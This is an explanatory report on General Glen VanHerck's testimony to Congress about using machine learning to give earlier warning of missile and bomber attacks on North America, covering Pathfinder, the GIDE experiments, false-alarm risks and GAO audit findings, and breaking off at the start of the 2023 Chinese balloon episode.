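# General Glen VanHerck's testimony to Congress on artificial intelligence and homeland defense

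## VanHerck, his commands and the threats he described to Congress

General Glen D. VanHerck is a retired US Air Force officer who commanded US Northern Command (USNORTHCOM) and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) from August 2020 to February 2024. In those years he testified to Congress more than a dozen times on the defense of North America. He argued that the United States could no longer count on seeing an attack coming, and that applying machine learning to data its sensors already collected would give leaders earlier warning and more time to decide.

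VanHerck entered the Air Force in 1987 through the officer training program at the University of Missouri, according to his official U.S. Air Force biography, *General Glen D. VanHerck* (2023). He flew the F-15C fighter and the B-2 stealth bomber, commanded two bomb wings, and spent two years on global strike planning at US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces. He became Director of the Joint Staff in the Pentagon in September 2019. He had therefore spent much of his career on American long-range strike before he warned lawmakers about Russian and Chinese long-range strike capabilities. He has been on the board of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance since October 2025, according to its page *Glen VanHerck*.

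USNORTHCOM is the US military command responsible for defending the homeland. It also supports civil authorities in emergencies such as hurricanes, wildfires and the Covid-19 pandemic, and works with the armed forces of Mexico and the Bahamas. Its commander operates the country's defense against long-range ballistic missiles, as Senator Jack Reed reminded VanHerck at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nominations of Lieutenant General Glen D. VanHerck* (2020).

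The United States and Canada have run NORAD jointly since 1958. It has three missions: aerospace warning (detecting aircraft and missiles that approach North America), aerospace control (policing the airspace, with fighters if necessary) and, since 2006, maritime warning. A Canadian three-star officer is deputy commander, and Canada's prime minister agreed to VanHerck's nomination. One American general commands both NORAD and USNORTHCOM. As head of NORAD, VanHerck had to tell both governments whether an attack was under way, and as head of USNORTHCOM he would have had to help stop it.

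General Gregory Guillot took over both commands on 5 February 2024, according to the US military's news service (DVIDS, 2024). He gave that year's posture testimony to the Senate on 14 March.

### Posture hearings

Each year the Senate and House armed services committees question senior commanders while reviewing the Pentagon's request for the coming fiscal year. VanHerck was a witness at the House hearing of 8 March 2022. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' notice for that hearing, *National Security Challenges and U.S. Military Activity in North and South America* (2022), listed its purpose as testimony on security challenges and "force posture", meaning where forces are and how ready they are. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command* (2023) formally reviewed the defense authorization request for fiscal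 year 2024.

The commander submits a written posture statement on threats, readiness and needs, then speaks for a few minutes and takes questions. Combatant commanders generally operate equipment that the armed services buy, so they can use the hearing to tell Congress what to buy next. The commander therefore describes the threat and requests the remedy in the same document. The committees often move to a closed session for classified matters, so the public record leaves out some of the intelligence behind the claims.

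VanHerck appeared at six posture hearings before full committees:

- 16 March 2021, Senate Armed Services Committee
- 14 April 2021, House Armed Services Committee (his statement is among USNORTHCOM's *Transcripts*)
- 8 March 2022, House Armed Services Committee
- 24 March 2022, Senate Armed Services Committee
- 8 March 2023, House Armed Services Committee, *U.S. Military Posture and National Security Challenges in North and South America* (2024)
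- 23 March 2023, Senate Armed Services Committee

He also testified before subcommittees, whose hearings dealt with nuclear forces, missile defense or space in more detail:

- 9 June 2021, Senate Strategic Forces Subcommittee: Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Missile Defense Strategy, Policies, and Programs* (2021)
- 15 June 2021, Strategic Forces Subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, on missile defense
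- 1 March 2022, House Strategic Forces Subcommittee: House Armed Services Committee, *Fiscal Year 2023 Strategic Forces Posture* (2023)
- 18 May 2022, Strategic Forces Subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, on missile defense
- 8 March 2023, House Strategic Forces Subcommittee, on the same day as the full committee: House Armed Services Committee, *FY24 Strategic Forces Posture* (2023)
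- 9 May 2023, Strategic Forces Subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2023), on missile defense
- 16 May 2023, defense subcommittee, in closed session: Senate Appropriations Committee, *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Request* (2023)

### The weapons and the radar line

At his confirmation hearing in July 2020, VanHerck named better detection of cruise missiles as his top priority, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Cruise Missile Awareness is NORTHCOM Nominee's Top Priority*. He told the senators, "If you can't detect them, we certainly can't defeat them."

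A cruise missile flies through the atmosphere like a small pilotless aircraft. It can stay low and change course, whereas a ballistic missile climbs into space and falls along an arc that radar operators can predict. VanHerck wrote in his first posture statement, *Statement of General Glen VanHerck* (2021), that Russia could launch cruise missiles at North America from its own soil, long-range bombers, attack submarines and surface ships. Russia had already built up stocks of nuclear and conventional versions, and he expected China to develop similar missiles within the next decade. He also wrote that NORAD had responded to more Russian military flights off Alaska in 2020 than in any year since the Cold War. He saw the flights partly as rehearsals for strikes, though the count included submarine hunters and intelligence aircraft as well as bombers.

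The main barrier to an air attack from the north is the North Warning System, a chain of radars across the Arctic coast of Alaska and Canada. The two countries began building it in the last years of the Cold War to replace an older line. Its difficulty with cruise missiles is partly geometry. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so anything flying low stays hidden until it is close. A standard approximation gives the greatest distance at which a radar can see a target, in kilometers, as

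4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height),

with both heights in meters. An antenna 100 meters above the sea could in principle see a bomber at 10,000 meters from about 450 kilometers away. It could see a cruise missile at 100 meters from only about 80. At 800 kilometers an hour, the bomber would take more than half an hour to reach the radar after coming into view, and the missile about six minutes. Hills and the missile's small size can shorten that further.

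Long-range missiles make the problem worse. A line of radars works best when a bomber must fly into view before it can attack. VanHerck warned senators in March 2021 that bombers could now fire from over Russian soil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NORAD*. The aircraft might then never come within range of the radars. He did not want to be left with only "end game defeat", a last-minute attempt to shoot down missiles already close to their targets.

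A submarine in the Atlantic or the Pacific can avoid the Arctic line. Quiet missile submarines are hard to track before they fire, so VanHerck listed undersea sensors among his needs in 2021. The Russian fleet grew during his command. In *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2024), his successor wrote that Russia's Northern Fleet received its first Severodvinsk-class submarine in 2014 and the Pacific Fleet received its first in late 2022. These submarines are nuclear-powered and carry land-attack cruise missiles. The West Coast now faced the same threat as the East Coast.

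Hypersonic glide vehicles pose a different problem, mainly for the radars and satellites that watch for ballistic missiles. A rocket lifts the vehicle and releases it to glide toward its target at more than five times the speed of sound. Ground radars detect it later than a ballistic warhead because it flies lower, and operators cannot work out early where it will land because it can turn. VanHerck wrote that Russia had put such vehicles on two intercontinental missiles in December 2019, and that they would strain his ability to provide "actionable warning and attack assessment". Attack assessment means judging what is coming, from whom and toward what, which a president would need to know before choosing a response.

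In the same March 2021 statement, he said he expected China's new hypersonic nuclear weapons in the next decade. Later in 2021, China tested a weapon in what Representative Doug Lamborn called a "hypersonic fractional orbital bombardment test" at a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing on 1 March 2022. A fractional orbital weapon enters orbit but comes down before completing a full circle, so it can approach from an unexpected direction, such as over the South Pole. Most American warning radars face north. Lamborn asked VanHerck to compare the two countries, and VanHerck said China had been pursuing hypersonic weapons "tenfold" to what the United States had done in testing over the previous year or so. This rough figure measures testing, not how many weapons China could use or how well they work.

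In 2021 VanHerck ranked China among the world's most capable cyber actors and wrote that in a crisis it could quickly turn from stealing data to disrupting American networks. In March 2022 he told the House subcommittee that the country was "already under attack every day in the information space and in the cyber domain", grouping disinformation with network intrusion.

Some of the weapons on his list were still unproven. He wrote that Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, and its nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, could strike from almost any direction "if perfected". His doubts about existing sensors did not depend on those two weapons. In March 2023, weeks after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, he told senators that he had voiced concern for three years about his ability to provide threat warning and attack assessment, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

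### Russia and China

In his first posture statement, VanHerck called Russia "the most acute challenge to our homeland defense mission" because it already had the missiles, bombers and submarines to reach North America with conventional weapons. The threat to the homeland from China was then mainly nuclear and cyber, but he expected China to gain precision weapons able to hit logistics sites on the West Coast "in the foreseeable future".

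A year later, on 1 March 2022, VanHerck told the House subcommittee that Russia and China were pursuing the same strategy. Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine five days earlier. Sasha Baker, a senior Pentagon policy official on the same panel, used a distinction the Defense Department was then adopting. She described Russia as an "acute threat" and China as the rival against which the department measured its own progress. The 2022 National Defense Strategy made the distinction official, using the term "pacing challenge" for China.

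The order of the written statements reflects the change. VanHerck discussed Russia first in 2021, while Guillot discussed China first in 2024 because of how its forces were developing. Guillot still judged Russia "the greatest military threat to the homeland today", even after two years of heavy ground losses in Ukraine. In both years, the commands publicly identified Russia as the country that could immediately do the most damage to North America.

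### Attacks below the nuclear threshold

VanHerck's boldest argument was that Russia and China had found a way to use these weapons against the United States without triggering nuclear retaliation. For decades, the country had mainly feared a nuclear attack and had relied mainly on the threat of nuclear retaliation to prevent one. VanHerck still considered that threat the foundation of homeland defense.

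American forces fight wars abroad with people and equipment sent from bases, ports and airfields at home. A country fighting a war near its own borders would gain if those forces arrived late. It could delay them by attacking a few points in North America with conventional missiles or cyber attacks, and it might hope the damage would also weaken the public's will to fight. Nuclear retaliation for such a limited attack would be vastly disproportionate, so the attacker might not expect it. A president without good conventional defenses would then have to choose between a very weak response and a very dangerous one.

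VanHerck told the House subcommittee that American reliance on "deterrence by cost imposition", or the threat of punishment, was "overweighted". He wanted more of what strategists call deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making the attacker doubt that it would succeed.

The strength of the evidence for these threats varies by country. Russia clearly has the means to attack, and it was using long-range conventional missiles in Ukraine when VanHerck testified. Guillot cited Russian public statements and deployments near North America in concluding that Russia would target critical infrastructure in a war with the United States.

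The case against China was weaker. Its cyber forces were already a danger, but Guillot wrote in 2024 only that China "may also be exploring" conventional missiles of intercontinental range. He said its new submarines would be a danger if China armed them with land-attack missiles, and he acknowledged that its intent for such weapons was "not fully known". VanHerck had told the House subcommittee two years earlier that both countries "intend to hold targets in the homeland at risk". Guillot agreed on the general strategy, but his agreement is only limited confirmation, since he held the same post and presumably drew on much the same intelligence.

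Russia has nuclear and conventional versions of its cruise missiles, and a radar operator cannot tell from the track which kind is coming. A Russian leader planning a limited strike would have to gamble that Washington would wait for the explosions before deciding whether it was in a nuclear war. That ought to make such a strike less tempting than VanHerck's account implies. It also makes one more dangerous if it comes, and he gave miscalculation as a main reason for concern. For both reasons, it is valuable to know early what has been launched and from where. VanHerck made earlier detection his first priority, ahead of new ways to shoot missiles down.

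## The case for AI: from earlier detection to more time for decisions

In his 2021 and 2022 posture testimony, VanHerck wanted AI to search sensor data for signs of an attack and show them to people sooner. He did not ask for software that would choose targets or order a response. Most of the AI he had in mind was machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

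VanHerck built his case on three terms. The first, all-domain awareness, is the ability to detect and track possible threats from the seafloor to space and in cyberspace, and it depends on sensors. In his 2021 statement, he listed undersea sensors, missile-warning satellites and over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to see far beyond the horizon. He expected to rely mainly on equipment the government already had, some of it improved by low-cost software changes, and to add "a limited number of new sensors".

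VanHerck called the next step information dominance. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 24 March 2022 that it meant using machine learning and AI to "quickly analyze, process, and deliver data to decision-makers". Although the word "dominance" implies a comparison with a rival, a command could meet this definition and still be slower than Moscow or Beijing. Leaders have decision superiority, by contrast, when they have more time and more options than a rival at the moment they must choose.

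Suppose an undersea microphone records a submarine leaving port and a satellite photographs the empty berth. Collecting both records is awareness. Using software to match them within minutes and alert an analyst is information dominance. If a commander then has two days to send a ship or warn the other government, while the submarine's captain still believes nobody has noticed, that is decision superiority. One stage doesn't guarantee the next, because a command with excellent sensors may leave the recordings unexamined, and a well-informed president may still have no good option.

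VanHerck did not set out his argument as a list of premises, but his testimony comes to this:

1. Russia and China can strike North America with little warning.
2. Leaders who learn of an attack earlier have more ways to respond.
3. American agencies already collect much of the data they need, but they leave it unprocessed or do not share it.
4. Machine learning can process that data in time to be useful.
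5. Leaders with more time and more options are better able to deter an attack and less likely to escalate by mistake.

The weapons VanHerck described support the claim that warning times are short, at least for Russia. AI is relevant only to the claims about unused data and fast processing. Early warning would have the same benefits if it came from a better radar or a well-placed spy.

### How much time earlier detection buys

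For example, if NORAD detects a cruise missile flying at 800 kilometers an hour when it is 400 kilometers from its target, 30 minutes remain before impact. At 2,000 kilometers, 150 minutes remain. If analysts notice crews preparing the bomber that will carry the missile, they could gain hours or even days.

VanHerck called this approach "left of launch", because earlier events appear further left on a timeline. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Testimony on United States Southern Command and United States Northern Command* (2021), he said he wanted to get "left of the archer", meaning before the bomber takes off or the submarine sails. American officials also use "left of launch" for disabling a missile before it leaves the ground, for example with a cyber attack, but VanHerck used it mainly for deterring an attack or calming a crisis.

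Leaders cannot spend all of those minutes deciding. The time they have is roughly

distance ÷ speed − time to confirm the threat − time to carry out a response.

If staff need 15 minutes to confirm the missile and fighters need 10 to get into position, leaders have five minutes to decide if it is detected at 400 kilometers and 125 minutes if it is detected at 2,000. Software that cut confirmation to five minutes would add ten minutes in either case, whereas detecting the missile at the greater distance adds two hours. Against a slow missile, AI would therefore help much more by finding something people had missed than by speeding up work on a track they already had. Saving ten minutes matters a great deal against a hypersonic weapon, which at 6,000 kilometers an hour would cover 2,000 kilometers in only 20 minutes.

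VanHerck told senators in 2021 that nuclear retaliation and a last-minute shootdown would both be "very escalatory". The following year, Senator Deb Fischer asked him to explain his warnings about "strategic deterrence failure". He answered that early warning protects the continuity of government and the survival of American nuclear forces. He said that when NORAD cannot see what is coming, it has to assume "that those threats might be nuclear threats".

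Earlier detection of Russian missiles would give officials more time to count them, compare their tracks with other intelligence and contact the Kremlin, although it would not establish whether the missiles were nuclear.

More time also does not give a commander the authority to act. VanHerck told Senator Angus King in 2022 that the threats to the homeland were mostly in other commanders' areas, such as Europe and the Pacific. If his analysts saw bombers preparing at a Russian base, another headquarters might control the forces best placed to respond. He therefore paired information dominance with plans that joined the commands, which software cannot supply.

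### Data that agencies hold but do not use

VanHerck wrote in 2021 that "incompatible systems and antiquated organizational structures" had trapped vast amounts of data. He also blamed a culture that favored keeping information in compartments. Admiral Craig Faller, then head of US Southern Command, the military headquarters for Central and South America and the Caribbean, made a similar complaint at the same hearing. He said the government's own policies had created some of the barriers.

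If they were right, part of the remedy is organizational. Software cannot analyze data that an agency refuses to release, and fast analysis helps little if the result stays in one agency's computer. VanHerck accepted this, writing that changing the culture mattered even more than better technology for using the data, and he asked for changes to how the government shares it.

For some threats, the data did not exist. In 2022 VanHerck told senators that he depended on companies and towns to voluntarily report cyber attacks outside federal networks, so "we do not know exactly what we do not know". He also said he lacked the awareness needed to defend against hypersonic weapons. Machine learning can find faint signals in recorded data, but it cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked up. His claim about unused data is therefore stronger for aircraft and cruise missiles that pass within range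 of existing radars than for threats that avoid those radars.

Southern Command was already using AI in a way that resembles VanHerck's proposal. General Laura Richardson, Faller's successor, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2022 that her staff used it to sort quickly through unclassified data, then used the results to direct their few high-end surveillance assets, a method known as "tip and cue". The method suits a command that looks for drug traffickers every day, because a false lead wastes only a flight and staff can learn from each result. The committee's chairman, Jack Reed, asked how successful the work was, but Richardson gave no figures.

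### Rare attacks, false alarms and deception

Attacks on North America are much harder to learn from, because no country has ever fired a cruise missile at it. Developers must rely on simulations, test flights and missiles fired in wars elsewhere. VanHerck cited an Air Force demonstration from September 2020 in which a network with built-in machine learning detected, tracked and identified a simulated cruise missile. The exercise is evidence that the parts of such a network could work together, but it is weak evidence that the network would recognize an enemy trying to stay hidden.

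Another method is to train software on ordinary air and sea traffic and have it flag anything unusual. This needs no examples of an attack, but most unusual events have innocent causes, such as a lost pilot, a broken transponder or an exercise.

If real preparations for attack are rare, even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. Software that checked for them once an hour and wrongly raised an alarm in one check out of every thousand would give about nine false alarms a year. If a rival prepared an attack once in 50 years, analysts would see nearly 440 false alarms for each real one. Cutting the error rate to a tenth would still leave about 44. Developers could also reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it would then be more likely to miss quiet preparations, the kind VanHerck most wanted to catch.

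Nine false alarms a year are no burden if an analyst just takes another look, but they are dangerous if each one puts bombers on alert. Fighters took off during a false alarm at NORAD on 9 November 1979. NORAD's computers had displayed a massive Soviet missile attack after data from an exercise got into the live warning system. Officers checked directly with the radars and satellites, found no missiles and dismissed the warning within minutes.

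They could do so because the original sensors gave them an independent check. VanHerck wanted to combine data from many sensors into one shared picture. That can make errors easier to catch, since several sources must agree, but it can also hide disagreement between sensors that would have warned an experienced officer. Much depends on whether analysts can still see the raw data behind the picture.

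A rival can also try to mislead the software. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egypt repeatedly held exercises near the Suez Canal, and that spring Israel carried out a costly partial mobilization for an attack that did not come. In October, Israeli intelligence saw the real build-up, but senior officers mistook it for another exercise. A machine-learning system trained on data from the earlier months might well have made the same mistake.

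Russia has a similar opportunity off Alaska. Its frequent military flights there give American analysts plenty of data on how its bombers behave. Russia could also use those flights to skew any system trained on the data towards predicting that bombers approaching Alaska will turn back.

### Human analysts in the loop

VanHerck's main safeguard was human judgment. In his written statement to the Senate in March 2022, he said expert human analysts would always be needed "in the loop", meaning that people would assess what the software found before anyone acted on it. This is a sensible answer to false alarms, but it works less well for attacks that the software misses, because an analyst who reviews only what the software flags will never see them.

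People may also trust the software too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, in some cases with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little about it were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so NORAD's trained staff might behave differently, but the result suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some operators less careful.

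Training did not prevent a fatal error in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew decided to fire, killing both airmen, but they had little time and no good independent reason to doubt the machine. VanHerck's proposal would help with the lack of time, because an analyst who has two hours can check far more than one who has a minute. He could have said more about how early warning and human review support each other.

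VanHerck said very little about how AI could fail. He described in detail what could happen if leaders received a warning too late, but not what could happen if they received an early warning that was false. His 2021 written statement does not discuss error rates, deception or how well the software should perform before commanders rely on it, and he did not raise these subjects at the March 2022 hearing. The line about human analysts is the closest he came to addressing them.

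### Acting early, and stopping what comes

A true warning can cause trouble too. Suppose analysts see Russian bombers being loaded, and the United States responds by sending fighters north and ships to sea. Russian commanders may have been preparing an exercise, or a strike they had not yet decided to carry out. Seeing American forces move toward them, they might conclude they should act before those forces arrive.

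VanHerck replied that waiting is worse because the choices left at the end are the most violent. That argument is persuasive when the early response is quiet, such as checking with another sensor, calling the other government or moving likely targets out of danger, but less so when the response is a visible deployment based on uncertain evidence. More time allows leaders to start with the quiet steps, though it does not guarantee that they will.

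Senator King raised a different objection in March 2022, when he asked whether existing missile defenses could stop hypersonic weapons. VanHerck said they could not, "because we do not have the domain awareness". King replied that the country also lacked the technology to deal with them. He was right to separate the two problems, because guiding an interceptor requires much more precise data than warning that a weapon is coming, and even perfect tracking is no defense without an interceptor that can catch the weapon.

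VanHerck did recognize this at other hearings. In 2021 he told Senator Joe Manchin that satellites tracking hypersonic weapons would have to supply data good enough for systems "able to engage" them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NORAD Boss*, he told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that over-the-horizon radar was "not the end-all, be-all" and that its data had to reach "an end-game effector", meaning whatever stops the threat, such as an interceptor missile.

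Deterrence by denial depends on making an attacker doubt that a strike would succeed, and detection alone gives only some reason for doubt. VanHerck told Fischer in 2021 that ground-based interceptors provided deterrence by denial against ballistic missiles. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about it in 2022, VanHerck emphasized readiness and the ability to recover, and cited the military's work after hurricanes and wildfires. Even without AI, a country that can quickly repair a bombed port gives an enemy less reason to bomb it.

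Better detection can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. VanHerck said in 2022 that the United States must "continually demonstrate" that an attack would fail. Showing a rival how early its preparations can be detected might discourage an attack, but it would also help the rival learn to hide them.

American intelligence detected Russia's build-up around Ukraine in late 2021, and the US government publicly warned of an invasion for weeks. The warning gave governments time to send weapons, evacuate embassies and prepare sanctions, which supports VanHerck's claim that early detection creates options. Russia still invaded, which shows that deterrence depends on what the attacker expects to happen next, however early the defender detects the threat. The invasion does not show that warning would fail to deter an attack on North America, because Washington had already ruled out fighting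 for Ukraine.

### How his written statements changed

AI featured prominently in VanHerck's 2021 statement to the Senate. In the section "The Path to Decision Superiority", he predicted that once agencies had connected their systems, applying machine learning and AI to data from many sensors would let leaders "anticipate, rather than react to, competitors' actions".

In his March 2022 statement, VanHerck wrote that the technology "already exists". If so, the remaining problem was adoption, and Congress had less reason to wait for further research. But the claim was stronger than his evidence alone could support. Software that could sort sensor data existed in 2022, but that did not show that software could reliably recognize preparations for a rare attack.

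By March 2023, VanHerck had almost stopped mentioning AI in his written testimony. He named it only in the title of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to lead its work on data and AI. Two likely reasons are that the CDAO had taken over the experiments his command began and that a Chinese balloon had just drawn attention to gaps in the sensors themselves. He still made the argument about warning time. At that month's Senate hearing, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, he said that his difficulties in providing warning raised "the risk of escalation and strategic deterrence failure".

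He went further at the same hearing, saying he expected future homeland defense to include autonomous aircraft and vessels carrying both sensors and effectors, according to The Watch's *USNORTHCOM commander advocates for future technology to defend the homeland* (2023). In 2021 he had presented AI as a way to help people understand data. The aircraft and vessels would operate with some independence and could carry weapons, so the question of who approves their use is more pressing than it was for software that alerts an analyst.

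## The evidence: Pathfinder, the information dominance experiments and the Chinese balloon

VanHerck supported his claims for machine learning with examples from his own commands: an Air Force demonstration in September 2020, a prototype called Pathfinder and a series of experiments with other US military commands. In early 2023, a Chinese balloon and three smaller objects were an unplanned test of North America's air defenses.

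### The simulated cruise missile

The Air Force held its demonstration just after VanHerck took command. It was the second trial of the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), a project to connect the armed services' sensors and weapons. It ran from 31 August to 3 September 2020 at ranges in Nevada and New Mexico and over the Gulf of Mexico, according to The War Zone's *MQ-9 Reaper, Howitzer, Rocket Toting F-16 All Shoot Down Mock Cruise Missiles*. Seventy industry teams and 65 government teams took part from 30 locations, according to Terra Daily's *Air Force destroys surrogate cruise missile in hypervelocity projectile test*.

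Old and new sensors tracked a BQM-167, a target drone standing in for a cruise missile, over White Sands in New Mexico. The sensors sent their data to an operations center, where airmen ordered an Army howitzer to fire, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Smart’ Bullet Downs Cruise Missile in 2nd ABMS Test*. The howitzer's high-speed guided shell destroyed the target. An F-16 fighter shot down another mock missile with a laser-guided rocket.

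VanHerck (2021) said in his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee that June, *Statement of General Glen D. VanHerck, United States Air Force*, that machine learning built into the network had helped detect, track and identify the missile. He called the event a "brief but exciting glimpse into the future". Dahlgren wrote in *Air Force Intercepts Missile with Hypervelocity Projectile* that the test showed the system could combine data from several sensors to complete an engagement.

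That was a real achievement, but the crews found and shot down missiles already in flight, the last-minute defense VanHerck hoped to avoid relying on. They did not have to notice an enemy preparing to attack.

It is also hard to tell how much the AI contributed. The exercise tested new sensors, faster data links and a new kind of shell in the same week, and VanHerck did not compare the network's performance with and without machine learning. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, said the organizers wanted to confront participants with "a dizzying array of information". That made the exercise harder than a simple shooting test, but the organizers chose the distracting information, and everyone involved knew that mock cruise missiles were coming.

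### Pathfinder and the gyrocopter

Pathfinder addressed the earlier problem of noticing an aircraft at all. Radar antennas also pick up echoes from birds, rain, hills and road traffic, so software discards whatever looks too faint or too slow to matter before operators see it. Air traffic controllers set their filters to show airliners, and NORAD sets its filters to show bombers and missiles, so both can miss a small aircraft.

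VanHerck told the subcommittee that Pathfinder used "automation and machine learning models" to combine data from several military and civilian air sensors into one picture. He did not describe the models. Such software generally places every echo on a common map and clock, works out which echoes probably came from the same object, and joins them into a track.

Software can combine faint radar echoes into strong evidence. Suppose random noise produces a faint echo at a given spot on 1 percent of a radar's sweeps. A single echo there means little, but two radars with independent noise would both show one by chance only once in 10,000 sweeps, and on two sweeps in a row only about once in 100 million.

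The multiplication fails when the radars share a source of error. For example, both radars will detect a flock of geese, because it is a real object. Combining sensors is therefore better for detecting an object than for identifying it.

VanHerck's main example was a gyrocopter, a small open aircraft held up by an unpowered rotor. On 15 April 2015 Doug Hughes, a mail carrier from Florida, flew one from Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, through the restricted airspace around Washington and landed on the Capitol's West Lawn. He was carrying letters to members of Congress about campaign finance.

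In March 2021 VanHerck told the Senate Armed Services Committee that no single sensor in the area, including NORAD's, had detected the gyrocopter. He said his staff then used Pathfinder to examine data "left on the cutting room floor" and found the gyrocopter in it.

Michael Huerta, then head of the Federal Aviation Administration, gave a somewhat different account two weeks after the flight. He told a House committee that the gyrocopter had appeared on air traffic controllers' radar as an "irregular symbol", the Associated Press (2015) reported. Controllers could not distinguish it from a flock of birds, a kite or a balloon. Investigators later reviewed the data and found a slow-moving object that had traveled about 70 miles from Gettysburg.

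The two accounts are compatible if VanHerck meant that no sensor had identified the object as an aircraft. They support his claim that agencies collect useful data and then ignore it. They are much weaker evidence for Pathfinder, because investigators had found the flight without Pathfinder six years before he testified.

Both searches also took place after the fact, when the searchers knew the date, route and destination. One success is a very small sample. A program that finds only one such flight in 20 would still have a 5 percent chance of finding the one it was given, and VanHerck could pick his example after seeing the result.

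VanHerck gave the senators no false-alarm rate. A better test would be to run Pathfinder on several weeks of data from around Washington, without telling its operators whether anything unusual had flown, and count how many birds and balloons it reported for every aircraft it found. Pathfinder was still a prototype in June 2021. VanHerck wrote that its combined picture would "someday soon be available in real time" to the people on watch.

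### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

Pathfinder covered the air around North America. VanHerck also wanted commanders in Europe, the Pacific and elsewhere to see the same data as his own staff, since a threat to the homeland would probably begin in their regions. His commands started the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) in December 2020 to test this data sharing.

The second round, in March 2021, brought together leaders from all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. VanHerck wrote that they shared information in "near real-time" while NORAD flew real aircraft in an accompanying exercise. Companies helped put data from different kinds of sensors into one system, and the participants used it to plan responses across several commands. In his view, this "demonstrated the power" of AI tools, but he offered no measurements.

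A third round in July 2021 centered on a threat to a supply route such as the Panama Canal. Participants used three software tools. Cosmos gave the commands a shared online workspace, Gaia displayed activity around the world, and Lattice tracked threats and suggested responses.

VanHerck described the results at the Pentagon on 28 July, according to GovCIO Media's *AI Helps USNORTHCOM Mission with Rapid Distribution of Data*. When data from one sensor crossed a set threshold, software could prompt another, such as an imaging satellite, to take a closer look. Southern Command used this "tip and cue" method against drug traffickers. VanHerck said it could provide warning well before an attack: "I'm talking not minutes and hours. I'm talking days," Defense Daily reported.

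Days of warning are plausible for some threats, because crews need time to load a bomber or prepare a submarine. But the result depends heavily on where operators set the threshold for an alert. Extra cars outside a submarine base might mean that a crew is about to sail, or that families are visiting. Judging the claim requires knowing how often the software raised false alarms.

There is better evidence that GIDE sped up planning. In his March 2022 statement, VanHerck wrote that commands had produced coordinated courses of action in hours. This claim is easier to check than one about warning because an observer can time how long planning takes. However, a fast plan may still rest on a misreading of what the enemy is doing.

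The CDAO, the Pentagon's data and AI office, relaunched the series with its fifth round in January 2023 and planned a new round every 90 days, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Plans GIDE to Show CJADC2 Ultimate Example by 2025*. The office ran the sixth round with the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 5 June to 26 July 2023, DVIDS reported. It later added a smaller series, GIDE X, to work on integration problems that kept operators from fully using the new tools, according to MeriTalk.

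### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined GIDE in a wider review of how the Pentagon shares data between forces. GAO staff interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands for the resulting report, *Defense Command and Control* (2025). By then the Pentagon had held 12 rounds of GIDE, using live data on the networks commanders use for real operations.

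US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told the auditors that after adopting methods from one round it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The CDAO also joined two large data systems so that planners could immediately see whether supplies would support a proposed operation. Previously, they had collected the information separately and combined it in documents and slides. Several commands adopted this tool.

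These results are much stronger evidence than a staged demonstration, because people used the methods in their daily work. But they tell us little about warning of an attack on North America. Central Command was already watching a region where American forces regularly fight. Its count of targets does not show how many it identified correctly.

GAO also found that many of the barriers VanHerck had described in 2021 remained. The military services had built systems that could not easily exchange data, and intelligence agencies often did not provide their data. Officials classified information so restrictively that commands struggled to share it. The officials GAO spoke with knew of no one working on a solution, and the leaders of the Pentagon's data-sharing effort said the problem was beyond their authority.

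Classification matters particularly for NORAD because some of its staff are Canadian. American officials can mark information as not releasable to foreigners, and GAO found that these labels are difficult to remove even when sharing would serve American interests. Better software will not help Canadian staff detect threats in data they are not allowed to see.

GAO called the CDAO's efforts "promising" but found that the organizers had not shared their lessons widely, so other commands might spend time on problems already solved elsewhere. The Pentagon also had no framework for judging whether its many data projects were moving toward the same goal. GAO warned that without one, commands would keep working on their own needs without knowing whether they were helping the wider effort. The Pentagon fully accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the one that called for a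 framework.

Pathfinder's later history is harder to follow. GAO's examples of large data-sharing projects include a Northern Command "Artificial Intelligence-based decision support system" that helps staff anticipate and monitor "destabilizing activities", but GAO did not link this system to Pathfinder.

In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programs would continue "uninterrupted" (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). That should include GIDE if the series is still running.

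The office's flagship is now the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. Its use grew quickly across the military in 2026, so VanHerck's general idea of putting many sources of data into one AI-assisted picture is now widely accepted. Outsiders may find its performance harder to judge, though. Vincent reported that the office had removed most of its leadership positions from its website and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven.

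### The Chinese balloon

On 28 January 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon entered American airspace over Alaska at about 60,000 feet. It drifted across western Canada, re-entered the United States over Idaho three days later and crossed the country. An F-22 fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

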